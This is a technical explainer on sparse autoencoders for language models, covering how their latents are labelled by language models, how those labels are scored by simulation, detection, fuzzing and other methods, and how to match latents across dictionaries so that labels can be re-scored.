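# Re-scoring automated feature explanations on a different sparse autoencoder

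## Sparse autoencoders, their latents and machine-written labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large set learned in training. Researchers train SAEs because these directions are often easier to interpret than the model's own units. For example, one direction may be active on legal citations and another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A trained SAE has thousands or millions of directions, too many for people to read through, so language models write a short description, or label, for each. Researchers keep training new SAEs of other sizes and settings on the same models, and they could reuse the old labels. Re-scoring tests whether an old label still fits by finding the direction in the new SAE that the label should describe and measuring how well the label predicts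 when that direction is active.

### From neurons to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running version of this vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for at least two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes behaviour tied to both.

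The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. A 2,000-dimensional space can hold at most 2,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more properties than that must let some directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm as long as most properties are absent from most tokens. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlap, when perpendicular directions do not line up with the neurons. In both cases it makes sense to look for directions instead of interpreting individual neurons.

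An SAE does so in two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a much longer vector, with $h$ entries. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries of $\mathbf{a}$ to zero. The output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ approximates $\mathbf{x}$, and training reduces the difference between them while keeping few entries of $\mathbf{a}$ above zero.

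Each of the $h$ units is a latent. Its row in the encoder matrix and its bias determine when it fires and how strongly, and its column in the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the copy. Many papers call the latent itself a "feature". The latents of a trained SAE make up its dictionary, and the number of latents, $h$, is its width. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token.

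For a toy dictionary, let $d = 2$ and $h = 3$, let the decoder bias be zero, and let $\sigma$ be the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero.

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For a token with $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, the encoder computes −1, −2 and 5. Only latent 3 fires, and the copy is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the input exactly. For a token with $\mathbf{x} = (4, 0)$, the encoder computes 4, −8 and 2. Latents 1 and 3 both fire, and the copy is (5.2, 1.6), a poor match for (4, 0). One latent fires on the first token and two on the second, so L0 over this tiny corpus is 1.5.

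Real dictionaries are far larger and sparser. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired, compared with 2% in the smallest. That leaves only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary that a label could describe.

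### How SAEs stay sparse

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and in the term of the training loss that goes with it.

- The standard early design uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all activations, times a coefficient, to the training loss. The penalty also makes activations too small where a latent rightly fires, an effect that Barez and colleagues call shrinkage.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token and zeroes the rest.
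- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest outputs across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, zeroes any output below a learned threshold, and its loss penalises the number of active latents directly.
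- Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries in one: the first block of latents must reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ alone, then the first two blocks together, and so on. The nesting leaves the sparsity to one of the rules above. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used BatchTopK in their experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

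People who train a sparse autoencoder with TopK or BatchTopK choose its L0 in advance. Those who use an L1 penalty or JumpReLU choose a coefficient instead and find out the L0 afterwards, which is why some published dictionaries have an L0 of exactly 50 and others have an L0 of 41 or 82.

The choice of activation rule affects which label fits a latent. In the toy dictionary, latent 3 fires on both tokens under ReLU. TopK with $k = 1$ would keep only latent 1 on the second token and would reconstruct that token exactly. Latent 3 would then fire only on the first token, so a label covering both would be too broad, even though the latent's decoder direction is unchanged. In real training, the directions change too.

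### Writing and testing a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used open-source pipeline. The pipeline first runs the model and the SAE over a corpus and records where each latent fires. The corpus was 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection, in stretches of 256 tokens. Even with that much text, many latents had few examples. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. The share of the larger dictionary that never fired fell to 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

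The pipeline then picks 40 example texts per latent, each 32 tokens long. Picking only the texts with the strongest activations tends to give concise, specific labels that miss the weaker cases. Sampling evenly across the range of activation strengths covers more of those cases but can produce a label too broad to be useful. Two labels for the same latent can therefore differ just because the examples were sampled differently.

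A language model called the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) then receives the texts, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes the label. For example, one latent fired in phrases such as "will return to about its" and "were forced to retreat". Its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

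Last, a scorer, also a language model, tests the label. It receives the label and a fresh set of texts, and predicts which ones make the latent fire. The score depends on how often it is right. To compare ways of writing labels, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts in which the latent fires and 100 in which it does not fire, for each latent.

This last step can also score a label against a latent from a different SAE, because the scorer takes only the label and some texts with known activations. Re-scoring therefore needs no new method, but the experimenter has to choose which latent to test.

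### What can change between two dictionaries

Comparing two SAEs makes most sense when both take their input from the same layer and the same part of the model, because their decoder directions then lie in the same space. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares only pairs that meet this condition. Such pairs can still differ in six ways.

- Width. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of 16,000 and 64,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.
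- L0. A table in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the 16,000-latent dictionary for that layer at L0 values of 41 and 82, and the 64,000-latent one at 38 and 72.
- Architecture. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, while Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK.
- Random seed, which fixes the weights that training starts from.
- Training data. Llama Scope's SAEs learned from SlimPajama, a public corpus, and Gemma Scope's from proprietary text, according to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).
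- Model checkpoint. The language model underneath may have had further training, for instance to turn a base model into a chat model.

Public releases often change several of these settings at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers one dictionary with 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50 and another with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 100. If a label scores worse on the second than on the first, this comparison alone cannot show whether width or L0 caused the lower score.

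Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn many different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its decoder direction both matched the same latent in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means an identical direction). By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. A label that accurately describes an unshared latent in one SAE may not describe any latent in the other.

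The loss is smaller than those percentages suggest if the latents that fail to reappear matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly fire on infrequent surface forms. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the collection's dictionaries may agree with one another more than independently trained ones would.

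### Why latent numbers do not carry over

Databases file each label under a model, a layer, a dictionary and a latent number. The number is only a position in a matrix. Paulo and Belrose point out that reordering the rows of the encoder, with their biases, and the columns of the decoder to match does not change what the SAE computes. In the toy dictionary, swapping latents 1 and 3 would not change either copy. Nothing in training makes two runs put their latents in the same order, even if they learn the same ones, so the label of latent 3 in one dictionary can't be assumed to apply to latent 3 in another.

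In some SAEs, a latent's number is partly informative. In a Matryoshka SAE, a low number means that the latent belongs to an inner block, where the more general latents tend to be, but it does not identify the concept. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a newer collection in which each SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights in their existing order, so the numbers probably still match between the two SAEs. The labels may no longer fit, though, because both the latents and the underlying model have changed.

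In every other case, someone has to find the latent's counterpart first, and a single counterpart may not exist. A wider dictionary can split the texts that activate one latent among several narrower latents (feature splitting), or contain a general latent that doesn't fire where a more specific one does (feature absorption).

### Why anyone would reuse a label

The pipeline wrote its labels for a source dictionary, which a target dictionary has since replaced. Does a carried-over label predict the activations of the matching target latent as well as a fresh label that the same pipeline writes for that latent?

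The first reason to ask whether labels can be reused is cost. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. Testing labels now costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing at 200 dollars per million latents, while their cheapest test with a large language model as scorer costs 588 dollars per 100,000 latents, at 100 texts each. Qwen-Scope's two sets of SAEs for Qwen3-8B contain about 4.7 million latents over 36 layers. At those rates, writing the labels would cost under 1,000 dollars and testing them about 28,000. Reusing labels therefore saves little if they are all tested again. Skipping the tests would save much more, but bad labels would then go unnoticed.

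Dictionaries also go out of date quickly. Gemma Scope 2 followed Gemma Scope as soon as researchers turned from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and each new model needs "another SAE, another description set" (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026, *SharedSAE*). Old labels remain on public sites such as Neuronpedia, where users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

There is little direct evidence on labels carried over from one SAE to another. Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents by direction, activation and effect on the model's output, but treat agreement between labels as out of scope. Ognev and colleagues test whether one label can work for four different models. Among labels that passed a threshold for clarity, those written for the shared latents scored about as well as labels for each model's own SAE. But their method trains a single dictionary for all four models at once,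 so latent 500, for example, has the same role in each by design, which is not guaranteed when SAEs are trained separately.

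## How simulation, detection and fuzzing score a label

Scoring methods differ in what the scorer predicts from the label and the test texts. In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for each token. In detection it answers yes or no for each text, and in fuzzing it answers yes or no about a few marked tokens. The same label can score very well by one method and poorly by another.

### Simulation

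*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation to score labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the labels and was also the scorer. The scorer reads the label and a text that was not used to write it, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 (inactive) to 10 (the neuron's maximum). A language model assigns a probability to each of these numbers, so the method can use their probability-weighted average instead of the most likely number. If the scorer assigns 50% to 0, 30% to 6 and 20% to 10, the predicted activation is 3.8.

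The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predicted activations $s_i$ over all tokens $i$ in the test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The absolute size of the predictions doesn't matter, so a scorer that predicts 1 where the true value is 2 and 4 where it is 8 is not penalized.

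The choice of texts affects the result as much as the formula does. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of texts contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the texts with the strongest activations with texts drawn at random. Most of their labels still scored poorly, and the average top-and-random score for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Even a label with that score accounts only for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top texts.

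Simulation can also be harder to run on closed models. To score a whole text in one pass, the experimenter needs the scorer's probabilities at every position, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold. For this reason, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) could not use GPT-4 as their scorer in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* and used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead. Without those probabilities, the experimenter has to request a prediction for one token at a time, which takes far more computation.

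### Detection

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact activation strengths is mostly wasted effort for SAE latents. A latent is inactive on almost every token, so knowing whether it fires captures most of the variation in its activations. They treat a label as a classifier that should separate the texts where the latent fires from the rest.

The detection prompt assigns the scorer the role of a linguistics researcher and gives it a few worked examples, followed by a label and five texts in shuffled order. The scorer returns a list with a 1 for each text that fits the label and a 0 for each that does not, and it does not have to locate the active token. In one of the worked examples, the label is about positions in American football, especially the tight end. A text about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and a text about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* gets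 a 0.

The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on active and on silent texts:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of texts where the latent fires, and $TP$ is how many of those the scorer accepts. $N$ is the number of texts where the latent is silent, and $TN$ is how many of those the scorer rejects. The balancing matters when the two groups differ in size. An early version of detection by EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 silent texts per latent. A scorer that always answered yes would have had a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

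The median label in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for a random label.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing uses nearly the same prompt, but with double angle brackets around some tokens in each text. The scorer has to decide whether every marked token fits the label, and the right answer is 0 if even one does not.

Fuzzing uses some texts in which the marks surround the tokens on which the latent fires, and others in which the marks are wrong. EleutherAI's 2024 version takes seven active texts from each tenth of the activation range, marks five correctly, and marks randomly chosen silent tokens in the other two. Neuronpedia's version, described in *eleuther_fuzz*, uses 100 active texts with correct marks and 100 silent texts with random tokens marked in the same proportion. Both versions report balanced accuracy.

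Fuzzing scores from the two recipes aren't comparable, even though they share a name and a formula. When the wrong marks are in active texts, the scorer can find them only by considering the tokens themselves, but when they are in silent texts, it can often reject the whole text because the subject is wrong. EleutherAI found that its scorer failed almost completely on wrongly marked active texts, and suspected that the task was too hard for it.

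### One text under all three methods

EleutherAI uses a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate how a label can be wrong in different ways. Suppose one test text is "We won't stop at the next stop", which the tokenizer splits into eight tokens: We, won, 't, stop, at, the, next, stop. The latent fires only on the fourth token. The table shows what happens if the scorer applies each label literally.

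| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing, first "stop" marked | Fuzzing, "the" marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | r = 1 | yes (right) | yes (right) | no (right) |
| the word "stop" | r = 0.65 | yes (right) | yes (right) | no (right) |
| "stop" after "don't" | all zeros, r undefined | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | no (right) |

The label in the last row is too narrow, and every method shows this when an active text contains "won't". (Pooling the tokens of many texts before computing $r$ avoids the undefined value.) The label has low recall (the share of active texts that it accepts) but perfect precision (the share of accepted texts that are active).

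The label in the middle row is too broad, with perfect recall but low precision, and the tests don't reliably penalize it. Detection counts its answer as right, and so does fuzzing unless a random mark falls on the second "stop", one of seven silent tokens. Simulation lowers the score to 0.65, but only because this text contains that second "stop". Most active texts would contain the word only once, and on those the broad label would get a perfect correlation. This is why EleutherAI calls simulation biased toward recall.

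### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 labels on 100 texts each. The token counts are for one label.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
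| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Unlike the token counts, the dollar figures depend on prices at the time. Detection is cheap because 100 texts fit into 20 prompts of about 850 tokens each. About 600 of those tokens are the same instructions and worked examples in every prompt, so a provider that stores repeated text could charge less for them.

The real difference in cost between simulation and the other two methods is probably larger than the columns show. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, the median simulation score rose from 0.29 to 0.33, while the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Simulation seems to need a stronger scorer, so they suggest comparing detection or fuzzing by Llama with simulation by Claude, which makes detection more than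 50 times cheaper. Using a smaller scorer to save more can lower the scores, though. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same labels had a median of only 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection, so a score depends on the scorer as well as the label.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels from four layers of Gemma 2 9B with five methods: simulation, detection, fuzzing, embedding and surprisal. They then computed the rank correlation between each pair of methods. They also had people rate how well labels fitted texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). These ratings covered 81 labels and 700 texts.

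| Score | With fuzzing | With detection | With simulation | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing resembles simulation because both depend on picking the right tokens. A latent is inactive on most tokens, so simulation is mainly a matter of predicting which ones activate it. Detection resembles embedding because both work on whole texts. A correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation is low for two measures of supposedly the same quality, and a researcher would often choose different labels depending on which score they used.

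Fuzzing agrees best with people, but with only 81 labels, the difference between 0.69 and 0.59 could well be chance. The top of the rating scale is also about tokens, which may favour fuzzing because it scores tokens too. And people who judge a label against one text at a time can't easily tell that it would fit thousands of other texts where the latent doesn't activate.

How closely fuzzing and detection agree also depends on the setup. In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments on GPT-2, the two scores did not correlate for labels written from randomly sampled texts, probably because this version of fuzzing put its wrong marks in active texts, where the scorer did badly.

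Four latents that Paulo and colleagues picked out show how the scores come apart:

- One label described verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. The latent fires on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since a marked "is" clearly fits it, but 0.43 on detection. Linking verbs are in nearly every sentence, so the label is little help in finding the right texts.
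- A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. It's easy to tell a marked address from other marked words, but the simulator had to work out which parts of the address activate the latent.
- A label about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out the word "plus". It scored 0.43 on embedding, because texts that contain "plus" have no common subject.
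- A label about words for direction, movement or progression scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. The texts did mostly mention movement, and the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

None of these scores is simply mistaken. The label for linking verbs identifies the right token but the wrong context, and a detection score alone would not have distinguished it from a label that gets both wrong. This is a good reason to run detection and fuzzing together, as Paulo and colleagues recommend, especially for carried-over labels. A latent in the target dictionary could fire on the same words as the source latent but in fewer contexts.

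### Why a high score can go with low precision

Detection and fuzzing usually test a label on equal numbers of texts where the latent is active and texts where it is silent. But Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of ordinary texts.

Suppose a scorer given a certain label accepts 90% of the active texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is high, at (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. If the scorer then uses the label on 100,000 ordinary texts, and the latent fires on 0.1% of them, it accepts 90 of the 100 active texts and 4,995 of the 99,900 silent ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 accepted texts are active, so the precision is about 1.8%.

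In general, if the latent fires on a share $\pi$ of texts, and the scorer accepts a share $t$ of the active texts and a share $f$ of the silent ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

To raise the precision in this example to 50%, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. This large improvement in the label would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.925 to 0.950.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested scoring formulas for this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the best label for each neuron and added random inputs until it covered twice as many. Any sensible score should then fall, and they required a fall of at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Balanced accuracy fell by that much for only 54% of real neurons, because the fall is small when a neuron fires rarely. For example, if a perfect label for a latent that fires on 0.1% of texts doubles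 its coverage, it wrongly covers about 0.1% of the texts on which the latent doesn't fire. Its precision halves, but its balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.9995.

Some formulas passed both this test and a second one with labels that were too narrow. They include the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Pearson correlation, as long as the inputs are sampled uniformly. With top-and-random sampling, correlation detected the stretched labels in only 60% of cases. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Some of that drop may come from using just 50 inputs per neuron in the top-and-random version, and many of the neurons were from vision models.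 Still, the result fits an earlier finding from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tests whether a neuron fires on all the texts that its label covers and on no others. Bills and colleagues' labels with very high top-and-random scores had relatively low F1 scores on this stricter test.

Computing F1 on the usual 100 active and 100 silent texts would not help much. With the stretched label, the scorer would wrongly accept an average of only 0.1 of the 100 silent texts, so F1 would hardly change. The experimenter also can't simply put the measured $f$ into the precision formula, because even if the scorer wrongly accepts none of the 100 silent texts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. For a latent that fires on 0.1% of texts, the precision could then be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. A precise estimate needs either far more silent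 texts or better-chosen ones.

### Random and hard negatives

Most tests draw their negative examples, the texts where the latent doesn't fire, at random from the corpus. These texts vary so much that few resemble the ones where the latent fires.

Suppose the latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" fires on 0.1% of texts, and the word "stop" appears in 0.5%. The broad label, "the word 'stop'", has a precision of only 20%, because the latent doesn't fire on four in five of the texts that contain the word. But only 0.4% of the texts on which the latent doesn't fire contain "stop", so the label's balanced accuracy is 0.998. A test with 100 random negatives has a two-in-three chance of including none that contain "stop", in which case it can't reveal that the label is too broad.

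A hard negative is a text that resembles those that activate the tested latent but does not activate it. To find such texts, EleutherAI proposed computing the cosine similarity between the tested latent's decoder direction and those of the other latents, then picking close neighbours. The experimenter collects texts where a neighbour fires and the tested latent does not. For the "stop" latent, a neighbour might fire on "bus stop" or on "stop" as a command. Neighbours often fire on the same texts as the tested latent, so the experimenter has to check that the tested latent does not fire. EleutherAI's first attempt did not fully deal with this overlap, and the group reported those results only in an appendix.

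*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scored labels against both kinds of negatives in eight language models. The paper mainly studies a defect in SAEs. A few unusually large values in a model's activations can put almost all of the activations' variance along one direction, and each training run then builds that direction out of different latents. The paper proposes removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards.

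For each SAE, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct wrote labels for 100 random latents and for the 100 latents whose removal most damaged the underlying model's predictions. Each labeler then scored the other's labels on up to 50 active texts, 50 random silent texts (negatives) and up to 50 hard negatives, answering yes or no. The score is the AUROC computed from the odds the scorer gave to yes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets higher odds than a randomly chosen silent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

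For the random latents in ordinary SAEs, the scores averaged over the eight models were:

| Explainer and scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

About 30% to 40% of the apparent success above the guessing level of 0.5 disappears with hard negatives, as does the first pairing's small lead.

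The kind of negative can change which of two dictionaries looks better. With Mistral as explainer, the repair raised the score for GPT-2's most damaging latents from 0.665 to 0.715 against random negatives but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.619 against hard ones. Similarly, the score for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 0.586 to 0.699 against random negatives and practically didn't change against hard ones, going from 0.625 to 0.621. With Qwen as explainer, the repair raised scores for both models on both kinds of negatives. Still, comparing labels across dictionaries using only random negatives could show an improvement that disappears when the silent texts resemble the active ones.

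Hard negatives are drawn from a feature's neighbours in one particular dictionary. A wider dictionary probably has closer neighbours, so the test could be harder for the same label in one dictionary than in another. Feature absorption can also distort the result, because texts that fit a general label can end up among the hard negatives and lower the label's score because of a quirk of the SAE.

### What other scores add

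Embedding scoring uses a small model with 400 million parameters instead of a large language model. The model turns the label and each text into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them is the prediction. The score is again an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at about 50 dollars per 100,000 labels, so an experimenter can afford to use many more texts. The method responds to subject matter but largely misses which token is active, so it is better for filtering out bad labels than for comparing good ones.

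Surprisal scores use a language model's ability to predict text. If a label $z$ describes a text $x$ well, reading the label first should make the text easier to predict. For each text, Paulo and colleagues compute

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences". The AUROC then measures how well this gain separates active from silent texts. The scorer doesn't have to follow instructions or answer a question, but the method agrees little with simulation or with people, and its inventors think that the present set-up needs improvement.

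A label may score low on any of these tests because the texts that activate the latent have nothing in common, in which case no label can do well. Purity, meaning how far a latent's active texts share a single pattern, can be checked without any label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a language model four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask it to pick the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 latents of the small model SmolLM2 135M, people found the intruder in 65% of cases, and their success had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About one latent in seven had a success rate below 30%. If a carried-over label scores badly on a latent like that, a fresh label would probably score badly too.

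All the scores so far test a label against the texts that make a latent fire. Some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model toward words about reputation. The texts that make it fire have no simple common pattern, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. Tests that generate new texts from a label would not solve this problem, because they also check the label only against the latent's input.

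Intervention scores are meant for such latents. The experimenter boosts the latent while the model writes a continuation, then measures how much more probable the label seems to a scorer that reads this text instead of an ordinary continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{boosted text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Intervening strongly enough on almost any latent would make it look meaningful, because the model would repeat the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal intervention strength, which they measure by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The labels for this test come from a separate prompt, which shows the explainer the words that the latent promotes. In Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so some latents that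 seem uninterpretable from their inputs have a describable effect.

Bills and colleagues had earlier proposed a test, ablation scoring, that links the two sides. It replaces a neuron's true activations with the ones that the scorer predicted from the label, and measures how much the model's output changes. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[D(\text{output with predicted activations},\ \text{true output})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[D(\text{output with the mean activation},\ \text{true output})\right]}$$

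where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A label gets 1 if the model works exactly as before, and 0 if the predictions are no better than using the neuron's average activation everywhere. The test is expensive, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead after finding it a reasonable stand-in.

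## Finding the latent in another dictionary that a label should be tested on

A carried-over label can score low because it is a bad label or because the experimenter tested it on the wrong latent. Paulo and Belrose give an example of the second problem from two SAEs that differ only in random seed. One latent in the first SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label has a detection score of 0.87. The matching procedure paired this latent with one in the second SAE whose own label describes short groups of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, although the cosine similarity between the two latents is only 0.10. The label about country names would almost certainly fail on the second latent, however accurate it is for the first. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast in its scores, so it is an extreme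 case.

To avoid such pairings, the experimenter needs a measure of how similar two latents are and a rule for turning similarities into matches.

### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of source latent $j$ on token $x$, and let $d_j$ be its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The same quantities for target latent $k$ are $h_k(x)$ and $d_k$.

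Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle$$

It depends only on the trained weights, so a computer can compare every pair of latents without running the language model.

Activation similarity, or co-activation, measures how far two latents fire on the same tokens and in the same proportions:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

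The sums run over all tokens. Co-activation is 0 if the latents never fire together, and 1 if one latent's activations are a fixed multiple of the other's. For example, if the activations on four tokens are (3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4, 0), the latents fire together only on the first token, and their co-activation is 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36.

Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when the experimenter removes each latent's contribution. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, from the activation vector $a(x)$ to the output. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

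$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$$

and the similarity is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x e_j(x) \cdot e_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x |e_j(x)|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x |e_k(x)|^2}}$$

This is the most expensive measure, because each latent needs its own run of the later layers.

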